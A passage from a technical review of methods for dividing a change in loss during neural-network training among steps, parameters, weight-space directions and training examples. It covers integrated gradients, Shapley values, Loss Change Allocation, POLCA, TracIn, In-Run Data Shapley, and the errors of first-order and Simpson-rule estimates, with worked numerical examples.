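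They considered path methods, which integrate each coordinate's part of the gradient along some path between the two points. Citing a theorem that Friedman proved in 2004, they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness, the null player axiom, linearity (a slightly stronger form of additivity), and implementation invariance, which requires equal shares for two networks that compute the same function. They then claimed that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry.

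"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" acknowledges that averaging over several paths, as the Shapley value does, could meet the same requirements as integrated gradients. Its objection is partly practical. A 100 by 100 pixel image has 10,000 inputs, so changing them one at a time in even a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, whereas integrated gradients needs 20 to 300 gradient computations. The two methods can also give different answers. For the function min(x, y), as x goes from 0 to 1 and y goes from 0 to 3, x is always the smaller along the straight line and gets all the credit, but the Shapley value gives each coordinate ½. The paper calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

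Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, replied that the first claim is false. Friedman's theorem is about sharing the cost of a joint project, where greater demand never lowers the cost and no participant gets a negative share. Network outputs, like losses, can rise or fall, so negative shares must be allowed. Once negative shares are allowed, the axioms no longer exclude paths that double back.

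One such path, for the function xy on the unit square, starts at (0, 0), goes once around the square through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1), and then goes through (1, 0) to end at (1, 1). The integral is −1 for x and 2 for y. These add up to the correct total of 1, and the method satisfies all the axioms in the claim, yet x gets negative credit. Raising x or y never lowers xy on the square, so no average of paths without backtracking could give x negative credit.

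Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. Under this axiom, if moving any coordinate towards its final value never lowers the function, no coordinate may get negative credit. To prove the repaired claim for a smooth function that falls in places, they add a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem and then subtract the linear part. The methods that satisfy the original axioms and this one are exactly the averages of paths on which no coordinate reverses direction. Their paper left open whether some wider family of paths covers all the methods that satisfy the original axioms.

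The extra axiom matters for training because parameters often move back and forth. The per-parameter credits that Zenke and colleagues and Lan and colleagues computed follow the trajectory, so they can behave like credits computed along the path around the square. Step changes can't violate the axiom, since in the recorded order each fraction sₜ goes from 0 to 1 once and stays there.

The second claim also had a gap. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, noticed that symmetry restricts a path only when two coordinates have equal starting values and equal ending values. They constructed a rule that takes a straight path in those cases and a curved one in others, although they saw no reason to use it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed the gap by requiring that credit not depend on a coordinate's units, so converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius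 leaves the credit unchanged. Among single paths without backtracking, only the straight line satisfies both symmetry and this requirement.

They also proved that integrated gradients is the only method to satisfy certain other sets of axioms. One of these sets includes proportionality, which requires credits to be proportional to the amounts moved when the function depends only on the sum of its coordinates. The two-move example depends only on x + y, and its Shapley and Aumann–Shapley credits are both in the ratio 2 to 1. With (x + y)³ and the same moves, the Aumann–Shapley credits are still in that ratio (2.25 and 1.125), but the Shapley credits are not (2.125 and 1.25).

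Proportionality is natural for investors who pool their money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it is less obviously suitable for neural networks. In a model with one parameter, every loss depends only on the sum of the displacements. Proportionality and independence from units would then make each step's credit proportional to its displacement, regardless of when the step occurred, so anyone looking for the step at which the loss started to rise has to reject proportionality.

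People who agree on the axioms can still disagree about what to apply them to. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found that different ways of setting up the Shapley value give very different results, "rendering the uniqueness result meaningless". For a training run, the setup depends on what it means for a step to be absent. One can subtract the step's displacement and leave the other displacements unchanged, as in the table of 24 orders, or rerun the training without the step, which gives its leave-out effect. Each definition has its own Shapley value. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that asking which of two attribution methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The uniqueness theorems support this, because each shows exactly which assumptions lead to a given method.

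### For and against the recorded order

The chronological split credits each step with the change in T over that step. It needs no hypothetical runs because it evaluates T only at parameters the model actually had. It also works for discontinuous losses, for which Aumann–Shapley has no useful gradient.

The alternatives use the value of T at many points that training never visited. Twenty steps have over a million subsets, and the Shapley value in general depends on T at the point each subset leads to. Some of these points may be nonsense, for instance if late refinements are applied to a model that never went through early training. The optimiser also computes each displacement from the current parameters, so reordering the displacements may describe a run that it could never produce. For example, the reversed four-step run starts with a move of 0.125 from x = 0, but gradient descent on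 that proxy would move by 1 from there.

The argument against the chronological split is that it makes a step's credit depend on the step's position. The same move of +0.5 in y gets +0.125 after the move in x and −0.375 before it. If the two moves come from two batches of data and a random shuffle decides which goes first, it seems wrong to call one batch harmful and the other helpful. The interaction comes from both moves, but the split assigns all of it to the later one.

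Symmetry would rule out the chronological split, but not everyone accepts symmetry when cause and effect have a known order. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues that Shapley's four axioms are often too restrictive for explaining models, and brings in causal knowledge. Training has a causal order, since earlier steps influence later ones and not the reverse. The chronological split is therefore better for finding out when the target loss rose. An average over orders is fairer for comparing batches whose order was random, if holding the displacements fixed is a tolerable approximation.

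Within a single training step, all the parameters change at once, so they have no chronological order. Crediting them one at a time would require choosing an arbitrary order. The case for averaging over orders, or for following a straight line from the old parameter values to the new ones, is therefore stronger within a step than across steps. In-Run Data Shapley averages over orders in this way for the training examples that contribute to a step.

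### Basis, path and the size of a step

How a step's credit is divided among parameters depends on the coordinates used for parameter space, though the step's total credit does not. In the two-move example, replace x and y by their sum u = x + y and their difference v = x − y. The loss is now ½(u − 1)², so u gets the entire −0.375 and v gets nothing. Along the same straight path, x got −0.25 and y got −0.125. Credits change when parameters are mixed in this way, but not when the units of each parameter are changed separately. The few directions that accounted for most of the fall in loss in the work of Ghosh and colleagues are mixtures of this kind, and the same fall could look widely spread when divided among individual parameters.

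Checkpoints add a choice of path, since they don't record the route that training took between them. Suppose we have only the start and end of the two-move example. The credit of x is −0.5 plus the area under the path in a plot of y against x. If neither parameter ever decreased, that area is between 0 and 0.5, so the credit is between −0.5 and 0. If the parameters went back and forth, these limits no longer apply, because each loop shifts the credit by the area it encloses.

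A straight line between checkpoints gives the middle value, −0.25, but the line is a convention and doesn't recover the path that training took. *IG2* (2024), another method for dividing a network's output among its inputs, uses a bent path built from gradients, and its shares also add up to the total. Choosing a price index also implies choosing a path. According to *Divisia price and quantity indices* (Balk, 2005), every index that compares two periods corresponds to an integral along some curve between them.

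Dividing a step more finely can make the order within it matter less. If we cut each of the two moves into ten equal parts and alternate between them, starting with x, the credits are −0.275 and −0.1. With a hundred parts they are −0.2525 and −0.1225, close to the Aumann–Shapley values. Insurers and banks use the same method to divide a profit or loss among risk factors such as interest rates. Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2022), in *Sequential decompositions at their limit*, proved that the shares converge as the time intervals shrink if the profit is a smooth function of the risk factors. They also studied averages over the orders, which don't depend on how the factors are numbered.

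The Shapley value can change a step's credit when other steps are merged. The chronological split and Aumann–Shapley both give a merged step the sum of its parts' credits and leave every other step's credit unchanged. Let T = xyz, and let three steps each raise one parameter from 0 to 1. The Shapley value gives each step ⅓. If no checkpoint is saved between the steps in x and y, those two become one step. The Shapley value then gives the merged step ½, and the credit of the step in z rises from ⅓ to ½.

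The chronological credits add up consistently, but counting how many steps raised the target loss can mislead, because the count depends on how the steps are grouped. In the four-step run, three of the four steps raised the loss. Merging the steps in pairs gives credits of −0.375 and +0.2578, so one of the two merged steps raised it. Treated as a single step, the whole run lowered the loss.

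## How do existing methods share out the change within a step?

The events within a training step have no chronological order, so researchers have had to choose other rules for dividing the step's change in loss. Some methods divide it among individual parameters, some among directions in parameter space and some among training examples. Most methods begin with the first-order term ∇T(θₜ)·δₜ, which is easy to divide because it is already a sum. Several then correct for the curvature of the loss.

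The two-move example, with T = ½(x + y − 1)², can test these methods if a single step makes both moves, 1 in x and 0.5 in y. The Shapley and Aumann–Shapley methods both give −0.25 to x and −0.125 to y. The gradient at the start is (−1, −1), so the first-order shares are −1 and −0.5, which add up to four times the true change.

### Parameters

Synaptic Intelligence, which Zenke and colleagues introduced in 2017, multiplies each parameter's gradient by the parameter's movement and sums the products over training. It uses the current batch's gradient, which adds almost no computation because training has already calculated it. But Lan and colleagues point out that using this gradient overestimates how much each parameter lowered the loss on the whole training set.

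Calculating a parameter's credit with the same batch gradient that moved it overstates, on average, how much the move lowered the loss. Let g be the parameter's gradient on the whole training set and g + e its gradient on the batch, where the noise e averages zero. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η moves the parameter by −η(g + e). Multiplying this move by the batch gradient gives a credit of −η(g + e)², which is never positive, so every parameter seems to lower the loss at every step. Multiplying it by the full gradient gives −ηg(g + e), which averages −ηg². If g = 0.1, η = 0.1 and e is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5, the average credit is −0.026 with the batch gradient and −0.001 with the full gradient.

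Loss Change Allocation, the method of Lan and colleagues, therefore uses the gradient of the loss L on the whole training set. The first-order share of parameter i at step t is

Aₜ,ᵢ = (∂L/∂θᵢ at θₜ) × (movement of θᵢ in step t).

To allow for curvature, Lan and colleagues replace the gradient at the start of the step with a weighted average, (start + 4 × middle + end)/6, which is Simpson's rule for estimating an integral. The middle is halfway along the straight line between the old and new parameters. In the example, the slope of T in either coordinate is −1 at the start, −0.25 in the middle and 0.5 at the end, so the weighted average is −0.25 and the shares are −0.25 and −0.125. Loss Change Allocation is thus a numerical estimate of the Aumann–Shapley split of each step. They subdivided the steps further until the shares matched the measured change to within 0.001 per step and 1% over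 the run. The first-order shares overstated the fall in every network they tested.

The method needs at least one pass over the whole training set at every step, and usually more. For a ResNet-20, an image classifier with 273,066 parameters, this took 18 to 20 seconds per step on one graphics processor. A run of 5,000 steps would take 25 to 28 hours, and the shares fill about 6 gigabytes.

Lan and colleagues applied the method to small networks that classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or tiny colour photographs (CIFAR-10). They say that a parameter helps in an iteration if its share is negative and hurts if its share is positive. The table gives the average percentage of parameters that helped, ignoring those with a share of zero. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, which computes each gradient on a random batch. Here it is used with momentum.

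| Network and data | Helping, SGD | Helping, Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 57.79% | 55.82% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 53.97% | 51.77% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 50.66% | 50.30% |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 51.09% | 50.19% |

Nearly half of the parameters hurt in a typical iteration, even while the loss was falling fast. Most parameters helped in about half of the iterations and hurt in the other half, so no fixed group did the helping. In the ResNet with SGD, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 iterations on average. Lan and colleagues plotted two weights that show how this happens. Each weight moves downhill and helps, momentum carries it past the lowest point so that it hurts, and then it turns round and helps again. Batch noise also contributes. With batches of 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, the percentage of parameters helping in the ResNet rose to 56.2%, although the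 network did worse on test images.

These percentages depend on the choice of coordinates, as does any split among parameters, and they don't account for size. The shares were heavy-tailed, and the largest contributed about three times as much as they would under a normal distribution.

Each layer's shares can also be added up over a whole run. In ten runs of the ResNet with SGD, the first and last layers raised the loss overall, while all the others lowered it. The first layer lowered the loss for a few hundred iterations, then raised it more and more. Batch noise can't explain this, because the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, so a plain gradient step should lower the loss.

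Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, each update uses gradients that are on average nine steps old. When they trained the last layer with less momentum, so that its gradients were fresher than those of the other layers, its total share changed almost in proportion to the delay, from hurting to helping a lot. But the neighbouring layers helped less, and some began to hurt. This supports the timing explanation, and it also means that a layer's credit depends on how the rest of the network is moving. Freezing the last layer at its random starting values also improved the final training loss. The last layer doesn't always hurt, though. Every layer helped in the two MNIST networks in the table trained with SGD, and AllCNN's last layer hurt with SGD, but none of its layers hurt with Adam.

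Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation*, reduced the computation enough to study a translation model. They replaced the full gradient with the gradient on a freshly drawn batch at each update and averaged the shares over 15 updates, which only doubled the training time. Using a fresh batch also avoids the bias of Synaptic Intelligence, because the noise in that batch is independent of the noise in the update. To test the approximation, they trained on 10,000 sentences and computed the shares both ways. The two methods ranked the parts of the model in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.905 (1 means identical order).

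In the full experiments, Zhu and colleagues divided each group's summed contribution to the fall in loss by its number of parameters, so their results are averages per parameter. By this measure, the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word) contributed very little, and the embeddings of frequent words contributed far more than those of rare words. In the decoder, which writes the translation, higher layers contributed more than lower ones. A group with a low average could still account for much of the total fall if it has many parameters.

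### Directions

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) introduces POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), which computes a share of the loss change for each example along each direction in weight space. It uses directions because a skill may depend on many weights moving together, and splitting the change among individual weights would then scatter the credit. It treats examples separately because averaging the loss over all of them would hide a change that affects only some.

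The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction in which a small move changes the gradient only along that direction, and its eigenvalue is the loss's curvature in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues build their list of directions one checkpoint at a time, starting with the eigenvector that has the largest eigenvalue at the first checkpoint. At each later checkpoint, they remove everything that lies along the directions already on the list and add the most curved direction that remains. Finally, they discard any direction along which the average loss rose over the run, because the most curved directions often reflect back-and-forth movement.

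For an example z, a direction b of length 1 and a displacement δ from one checkpoint to the next, the share is

(b·∇L(z))(b·δ) + ½λ(b·δ)².

The first part is the first-order term along b, and λ is the curvature of that example's loss along b. Computing a separate Hessian for every example would take too much compute, so Kangaslahti and colleagues scale the whole dataset's curvature by how much the example's gradient along b changed between the checkpoints, relative to the change in the dataset's gradient.

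In the two-move example, the most curved direction is an equal mixture of x and y, with curvature 2. Along it, the first-order term is −1.5 and the second-order term is +1.125, and they add up to the whole change of −0.375.

In a real network, the shares don't generally add up to the measured change. The list contains a few dozen directions in a space of millions of dimensions, and any movement outside them gets no credit. The formula also leaves out interactions between pairs of directions. These are zero if both directions are eigenvectors of the Hessian at the current parameters, but most directions on the list come from other times in the run.

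An example's projected loss along b is the running sum of its shares in that direction since the start of training. Kangaslahti and colleagues plot this sum as a curve and, for each direction separately, group examples whose curves have similar shapes, using a clustering algorithm that sets outliers aside. Examples that improve suddenly at the same time and along the same direction may depend on the same skill.

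They first tried this on a task where they knew the skills in advance. They trained a transformer with about 9 million parameters to add pairs of three-digit numbers, and tracked its loss on 5,000 output digits. Some of those digits need a carry from the column to their right. Clustering the digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the columns, which the model learned at different times, but didn't separate the digits that need a carry from those that don't. The second column of the table gives the highest proportion of carry examples in any cluster. The third gives the proportion of clusters with a hidden breakthrough, meaning that the sharpest change in the curve came after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened.

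| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the best cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Shares of individual parameters | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, first-order term only | 0.948 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.355 |

When the digits are random, a carry into the tens column happens 45% of the time and a carry into the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, so the 0.514 from the ordinary loss is barely better than chance. The best POLCA cluster consists almost entirely of carries and contains about 74% of the relevant carry examples, not counting outliers.

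The choice of basis directions largely determined what was visible. Every row of the table used the same training run, and dropping the second-order term made little difference. Random directions, each a mixture of all the weights, revealed the carries almost as well as the Hessian's directions, although their best cluster missed more of them. They showed hardly any of the late breakthroughs, so using high-curvature directions seems to have mattered for those.

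The comparison with individual parameters is weaker than it looks. Kangaslahti and colleagues used only 50 of more than 9 million parameters, those with the largest values at the end of training, and a larger set might have done better. The comparison with the plain loss is also uneven, because the 50 directions gave up to 50 sets of clusters from which to pick the best, while the plain loss gave only one. They also chose the clustering settings to get the best results on this task.

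They then trained a model with 40 million parameters on English Wikipedia and followed 12,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) along 30 directions. Of the 26 directions that passed the test of lowering the average loss, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases in apposition, such as a job title set beside a name. When the projected loss of these appositions fell, the projected loss along the same direction rose for similar phrases that weren't in apposition, such as items in a list. Clustering on the ordinary loss found only one simple skill, finishing nouns that span several tokens.

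The evidence here is weaker than in the addition task because nobody knows which skills the Wikipedia model learned. Kangaslahti and colleagues described each cluster using automatic part-of-speech tags, then refined the descriptions by reading the ten examples nearest its centre. They acknowledge that this labelling misses many skills, that one Hessian direction could mix several concepts, and that the ideal basis is an open question. They tested only small models. Larger ones would probably need directions that take less compute to find than Hessian eigenvectors, and fewer checkpoints would leave less signal for the clustering.

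### Training examples

In plain gradient descent the displacement is a sum of contributions from the examples in the batch, so it is natural to ask which examples lowered the target loss. TracIn, a method from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, starts from the simplest case, in which each step uses a single training example. The idealised credit of example z is the sum of the step changes at all the steps that used z:

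credit of z = sum of T(θₜ₊₁) − T(θₜ) over the steps t that used z,

where T is the loss on one chosen test example. (TracIn's own scores have the opposite sign, so that a positive score means the training example lowered the loss.) Every step belongs to exactly one training example, so the credits add up to the total change, with no approximation. This is the chronological split again, with the steps sorted by example.

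The completeness depends on having one example per step. According to the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), that assumption is unrealistic because training on one example at a time would be far too slow. The survey's derivation also assumes no momentum. With momentum, the step changes would still add up, but part of each displacement would come from earlier examples, and the current step's example would get the credit for it.

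Even in the ideal case, the credits depend on the order in which training uses the examples, a weakness they share with the chronological split. Suppose the training set in the four-step run consists of two copies of the same example, A and B, and training alternates between them, starting with A. A gets the changes from the first and third steps, −0.5 and +0.1563, for a total of about −0.344. B gets the changes from the second and fourth, for a total of about +0.227. A seems helpful and B harmful, though the only difference between them is that A went first.

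For batches, Garima and colleagues found no obvious way to divide the exact loss change among the members, so they use the first-order term. If a batch has n examples and the optimiser averages their gradients, the credit of z for one step is

−(η/n) ∇T(θₜ)·∇ℓ(θₜ, z),

where ℓ(θ, z) is the training loss on z. This makes the division easy because the interactions between examples are all in the residual, which nobody gets.

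The calculation still requires the parameters at every step and the test example during training. The practical version, TracInCP, uses only saved checkpoints. For each training example, it multiplies the example's gradient by the test example's gradient and the learning rate at each checkpoint, then adds up the results. Garima and colleagues assume that training visits each example exactly once between checkpoints, with a constant learning rate, and they replace the unknown parameters at that visit with those at the next checkpoint. Under these assumptions, the scores approximately add up to the total. Otherwise, even approximate completeness is not guaranteed, although they argue that the score is still a useful measure of influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cautions that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less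 accurate.

TracInCP gives the identical copies A and B the same score because it evaluates both at the same parameters. Garima and colleagues regard ignoring their order as an improvement in one sense, because another run would visit the examples in a different order.

The amount of computation grows with the number of training examples times the number of checkpoints. To reduce it, Garima and colleagues often used only the last layer's gradients, or compressed the gradients with random projections. In their main test, they looked for wrong labels in CIFAR-10. They changed the labels of 10% of the training images, each to the wrong class that a trained network scored highest, and trained a ResNet-56 on the result. They then ranked the images by self-influence, the effect of a training example on its own loss. The top 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared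 with fewer than half for two other methods.

This is good evidence that TracInCP can find bad labels, but it doesn't test how the method divides a change among examples. When the training and test examples are the same, their gradients are the same, so the score becomes a sum of squared gradient lengths and the images whose gradients stayed large rank first. The ranking doesn't use the sign of a score or compare the effects of different examples on one target. The choice of checkpoint also affected which errors were found. The top 10% of the ranking contained more mislabelled deer and frogs at the 30th checkpoint and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned these classes at different times.

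### Interactions between examples in a batch

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) gives a rule for dividing the loss change among the members of a batch. Earlier versions of Data Shapley retrained the model on many subsets of the data. In-Run Data Shapley instead bases its scores on what the loss change at each step would have been if only some of the batch had contributed to the update. In *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026) class it with TracIn as a method that follows one training trajectory and needs no retraining. They also warn that individual examples' scores from any such method can reveal whether someone's data was in the training set.

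Let g_z be the gradient of the training loss on example z at θₜ, and let S be any subset of the batch. If only S contributes, the change in target loss is

U(S) = T(θₜ − η Σ g_z) − T(θₜ),

where the sum runs over the examples in S. (The factor η includes the division by the batch size.) To first order,

U(S) ≈ −η Σ ∇T(θₜ)·g_z.

Adding z to a subset changes this sum by the same amount whichever examples the subset already contains, so the first-order Shapley credit is simply

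φ_z = −η ∇T(θₜ)·g_z.

Apart from the sign convention, this is TracIn's first-order score.

The second-order approximation adds ½η²(Σ g)ᵀH(Σ g), where H is the Hessian of T and the sums run over S. When z joins a subset, this quantity grows by ½η² g_zᵀHg_z, plus η² g_zᵀHg_j for every example j already there. The Shapley value gives z half of each such interaction, so the corrected credit is

φ_z = −η ∇T(θₜ)·g_z + ½η² g_zᵀH(Σ g_j),

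where the last sum runs over the whole batch, including z.

In the two-move example, suppose one training example in the batch causes the move of 1 in x and another causes the move of 0.5 in y. Their first-order credits are −1 and −0.5. Adding the corrections of +0.75 and +0.375 gives −0.25 and −0.125, which are the Shapley values from before. The Aumann–Shapley method also splits every pairwise interaction equally, so the two methods give nearly the same credits when steps are short enough for the second-order approximation to be accurate.

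The correction also accounts for duplicate examples. Let T = ½(x − 1)², starting at x = 0. If one example moves x by 0.5, its corrected credit is −0.375. If the batch contains two copies, each moving x by 0.5, the corrected credit is −0.25 per copy, because the second copy lowers T by less than the first. The first-order credit is −0.5 per copy in both cases.

Wang and colleagues add up each example's credits across all the steps of a run. The method therefore takes the steps in chronological order and averages over orders of the examples only within a step. With exact Shapley values, the credits would add up to the total change in T. Even when a step's calculation leaves some examples out, it starts from the parameters that the run actually reached, not from those of a model trained without those examples from the beginning.

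A direct implementation would need a separate gradient for every example, but Wang and colleagues avoid this. For a linear layer, an example's gradient is a table of each input multiplied by each output gradient. The dot product of two such tables equals the dot product of the two input lists times the dot product of the two output-gradient lists. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, two dot products of length 1,000 therefore replace a calculation on tables with a million entries. Ordinary training already produces both lists, so if the validation example is added to the batch, training with first-order credits takes hardly longer than ordinary training. Computing second-order credits makes training about half as fast. Both are more than 30 times faster than the direct implementation.

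In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained GPT2-small, an early language model, on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection that had already been filtered. The target was the loss on the Pile's validation set. About 16% of the training texts had harmful second-order credits, meaning that on balance they raised the validation loss. (Wang and colleagues call these credits negative when discussing the experiments, but in their formulas a negative value means that the loss fell.) They removed the harmful texts and trained the model again. Whether they used first-order or second-order credits, the new run needed about 25% fewer iterations to reach a test loss of 3.75. This saving doesn't count the first run, which they needed to compute the credits. Removing texts according to influence functions, which use only the final model to estimate the effect of leaving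 out an example, helped slightly less.

Some of the removed texts were plainly of low quality, but others may only have differed from the validation set. A text's credit depends on the chosen target, so a harmful credit doesn't show that the text is harmful in general.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rewrite a training text, then measured where the original ranked among about 320,000 training texts when the rewrite was the target. When the rewrite shared only the original's topic, the original's average rank was 145.6 with first-order credits and 141.6 with second-order credits, so the curvature correction made little difference. Its average rank was 292 with influence functions and near 21,000 with a method that compares the words in the texts. Wang and colleagues conclude that authors may deserve payment for outputs that don't resemble their work. The ranks suggest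 that the credits reflect more than shared wording, but a high rank alone doesn't show how large a text's share is.

The method records credit at every step, so it can also show how credit changes during a run. When the target was a mathematical text, ArXiv papers received a far larger share of the credit than their share of the Pile. The credit for general web pages was positive in the first few iterations, then briefly negative, and ended up near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns the basics of language from general text early on, and that such text matters less afterwards. Their chart gives percentages only for sources that helped overall, so it doesn't show the complete split.

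The formulas assume plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each coordinate by an amount that depends on all the examples together, so the displacement is no longer a simple sum of their contributions. Wang and colleagues use plain gradient descent as a stand-in for Adam and report that this works in practice. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) argues that the original method doesn't extend directly to Adam, and addresses this problem.

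The table compares the methods.

| Method | What it divides | Among what | Do the shares add up to the measured total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | Training loss, using batch gradients | Parameters | No, batch noise exaggerates the fall |
| Loss Change Allocation | Loss on the whole training set | Parameters | To within 1% with Simpson's rule, but not with first-order terms alone |
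| POLCA | Loss on each example | Chosen directions | No, it omits movement in other directions and some interactions |
| TracIn, idealised | Loss on a test example | Training examples | Yes, exactly, if each step uses one example |
| TracIn, checkpoints | Loss on a test example | Training examples | Only roughly, if training visits each example once between checkpoints |
| In-Run Data Shapley, first-order | Validation loss | Examples in each batch | Only up to curvature, under plain gradient descent |
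| In-Run Data Shapley, second-order | Validation loss | Examples in each batch | Up to third-order terms, under plain gradient descent |

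## How large is the error when gradients are read only at steps or checkpoints?

Evaluating T at two checkpoints and subtracting gives the exact change in target loss between them without gradients, even if they are thousands of steps apart. Dividing that total among parameters, directions or examples does require gradients. Estimation error therefore matters for the shares, and for any changes between the checkpoints, where the loss wasn't measured.

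In some small image classifiers, the sum of the first-order terms overestimated the fall in training loss by factors from less than 2 to more than 40. Most of this error comes from the curvature of the loss, and computing gradients at a few more points per step can remove nearly all of it. Sparse checkpoints cause a different problem, because the path between them isn't recorded and no rule for combining gradients can recover it.

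### Curvature and the rules of integration

Suppose a step moves the parameters from θ to θ + δ. Let f(s) = T(θ + sδ) be the loss at a fraction s of the way along the straight line between them. Its slope is f′(s) = ∇T(θ + sδ)·δ, so the first-order term is f′(0), and the change in loss over the step is the integral of f′ from 0 to 1.

The first-order term treats the slope as constant. If the slope changes at a steady rate f″, the area is f′(0) + ½f″. The chain rule gives f″ = δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of T. Hence

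T(θ + δ) − T(θ) = ∇T(θ)·δ + ½δᵀHδ + smaller terms,

where the smaller terms involve third and higher derivatives. The residual is therefore about ½δᵀHδ, and doubling the length of the step roughly quadruples it. It is positive if T curves upwards along the step, in which case the first-order term exaggerates a fall or understates a rise.

Other rules estimate the same area from gradients at different points. For each rule, the table gives the true change minus the estimate, with the derivatives evaluated somewhere on the segment.

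| Rule | Estimate of the step change | True change minus estimate | Exact if T is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint (first-order term) | f′(0) | f″/2 | linear |
| Trapezoid | [f′(0) + f′(1)]/2 | −f‴/12 | quadratic |
| Midpoint | f′(½) | f‴/24 | quadratic |
| Simpson | [f′(0) + 4f′(½) + f′(1)]/6 | −f⁽⁵⁾/2880 | a polynomial of degree 4 or less |

Each further derivative of f brings in another factor of the step's length. Cutting a fixed path into twice as many short pieces reduces the error in the total to about a half with the left-endpoint rule, a quarter with the trapezoid or midpoint rule, and a sixteenth with Simpson's rule. For example, let T = x⁶ and x go from 1 to 0, so the true change in T is −1.

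| Rule | 1 piece | 2 pieces | 10 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left endpoint | −6 | −3.094 | −1.325 |
| Trapezoid | −3 | −1.594 | −1.025 |
| Midpoint | −0.188 | −0.715 | −0.988 |
| Simpson | −1.125 | −1.008 | −1.00001 |

The same rules apply to a single parameter's share, using only that parameter's part of the dot product. If the gradient at every step is already available, the trapezoid rule needs almost no extra computation, because the end of one step is the start of the next. The midpoint and Simpson rules need gradients at parameters that training never visited. Lan and colleagues compared Simpson's rule with the trapezoid rule, the midpoint rule and the higher-order Boole's rule, and found that Simpson's rule worked best for the same amount of computation. These rates of improvement assume that T is smooth, so they may not hold if T has a kink inside a piece.

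### The four-step run

In the four-step run, T has a curvature of 1 everywhere, so the residual of each step is exactly ½δ².

| Step | First-order term | Residual | Step change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +0.125 | +0.125 |
| 3 | +0.125 | +0.0313 | +0.1563 |
| 4 | +0.0938 | +0.0078 | +0.1016 |
| Total | −0.7813 | +0.6641 | −0.1172 |

The first-order terms sum to −0.781, nearly seven times the true change. They also get the timing of the harm wrong, because they show no change at step 2, when the target loss had already begun to rise.

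If the run continues until x reaches 2, T ends at 0.5, where it started, so the true total is 0. The first-order terms sum to −2/3. For any learning rate η below 2, they sum to −2η/(2 − η), which is −0.105 for η = 0.1 and −0.010 for η = 0.01. Each step's residual shrinks with the square of η, but a smaller η needs more steps to cover the same distance, so the error in the total shrinks only in proportion to η.

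Suppose we have only the checkpoints at x = 0 and x = 1.875. The left-endpoint rule multiplies the starting gradient, −1, by the whole displacement and gives −1.875. The trapezoid rule averages the gradients at the two ends, −1 and 0.875, and gives −0.0625 × 1.875 = −0.1172. The trapezoid result is exact because T is quadratic. Using two gradients in the trapezoid rule is more accurate here than summing four first-order terms, but it doesn't show when the loss fell or rose.

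### Errors in real networks

Lan and colleagues measured the error of the first-order terms for Loss Change Allocation. The table compares the sum of the shares with the measured change over the whole run. A negative percentage means that the shares added up to a larger fall in loss than the measured one. All the SGD runs except the one in the top row used a momentum of 0.9.

| Network and optimiser | Error in total, first-order | Error in total, Simpson with refinement | Average first-order error per step |
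|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, SGD without momentum | −4,249.64% | −0.27% | 0.114 |
| Fully connected, SGD | −171.10% | +0.001% | 0.0046 |
| Fully connected, Adam | −75.31% | +0.004% | 0.0020 |
| LeNet, SGD | −274.84% | +0.019% | 0.0084 |
| LeNet, Adam | −498.67% | +0.026% | 0.0150 |
| ResNet-20, SGD | −1,189.71% | +0.035% | 0.0102 |
| ResNet-20, Adam | −923.88% | +0.054% | 0.0079 |
| AllCNN, SGD | −1,371.69% | +0.137% | 0.0066 |
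| AllCNN, Adam | −972.61% | +0.075% | 0.0048 |

In the top row, the average error of 0.114 per step adds up to about 100 over the run's 880 steps. A classifier that assigns equal probability to ten classes has a cross-entropy loss of about 2.3, and the loss can't fall below zero, but the first-order terms would put the final loss near −100.

All nine first-order errors have the same sign. Lan and colleagues relate this to other findings that losses mostly curve upwards, which makes ½δᵀHδ positive. The errors therefore accumulate over thousands of steps instead of partly cancelling, as errors of random sign would.

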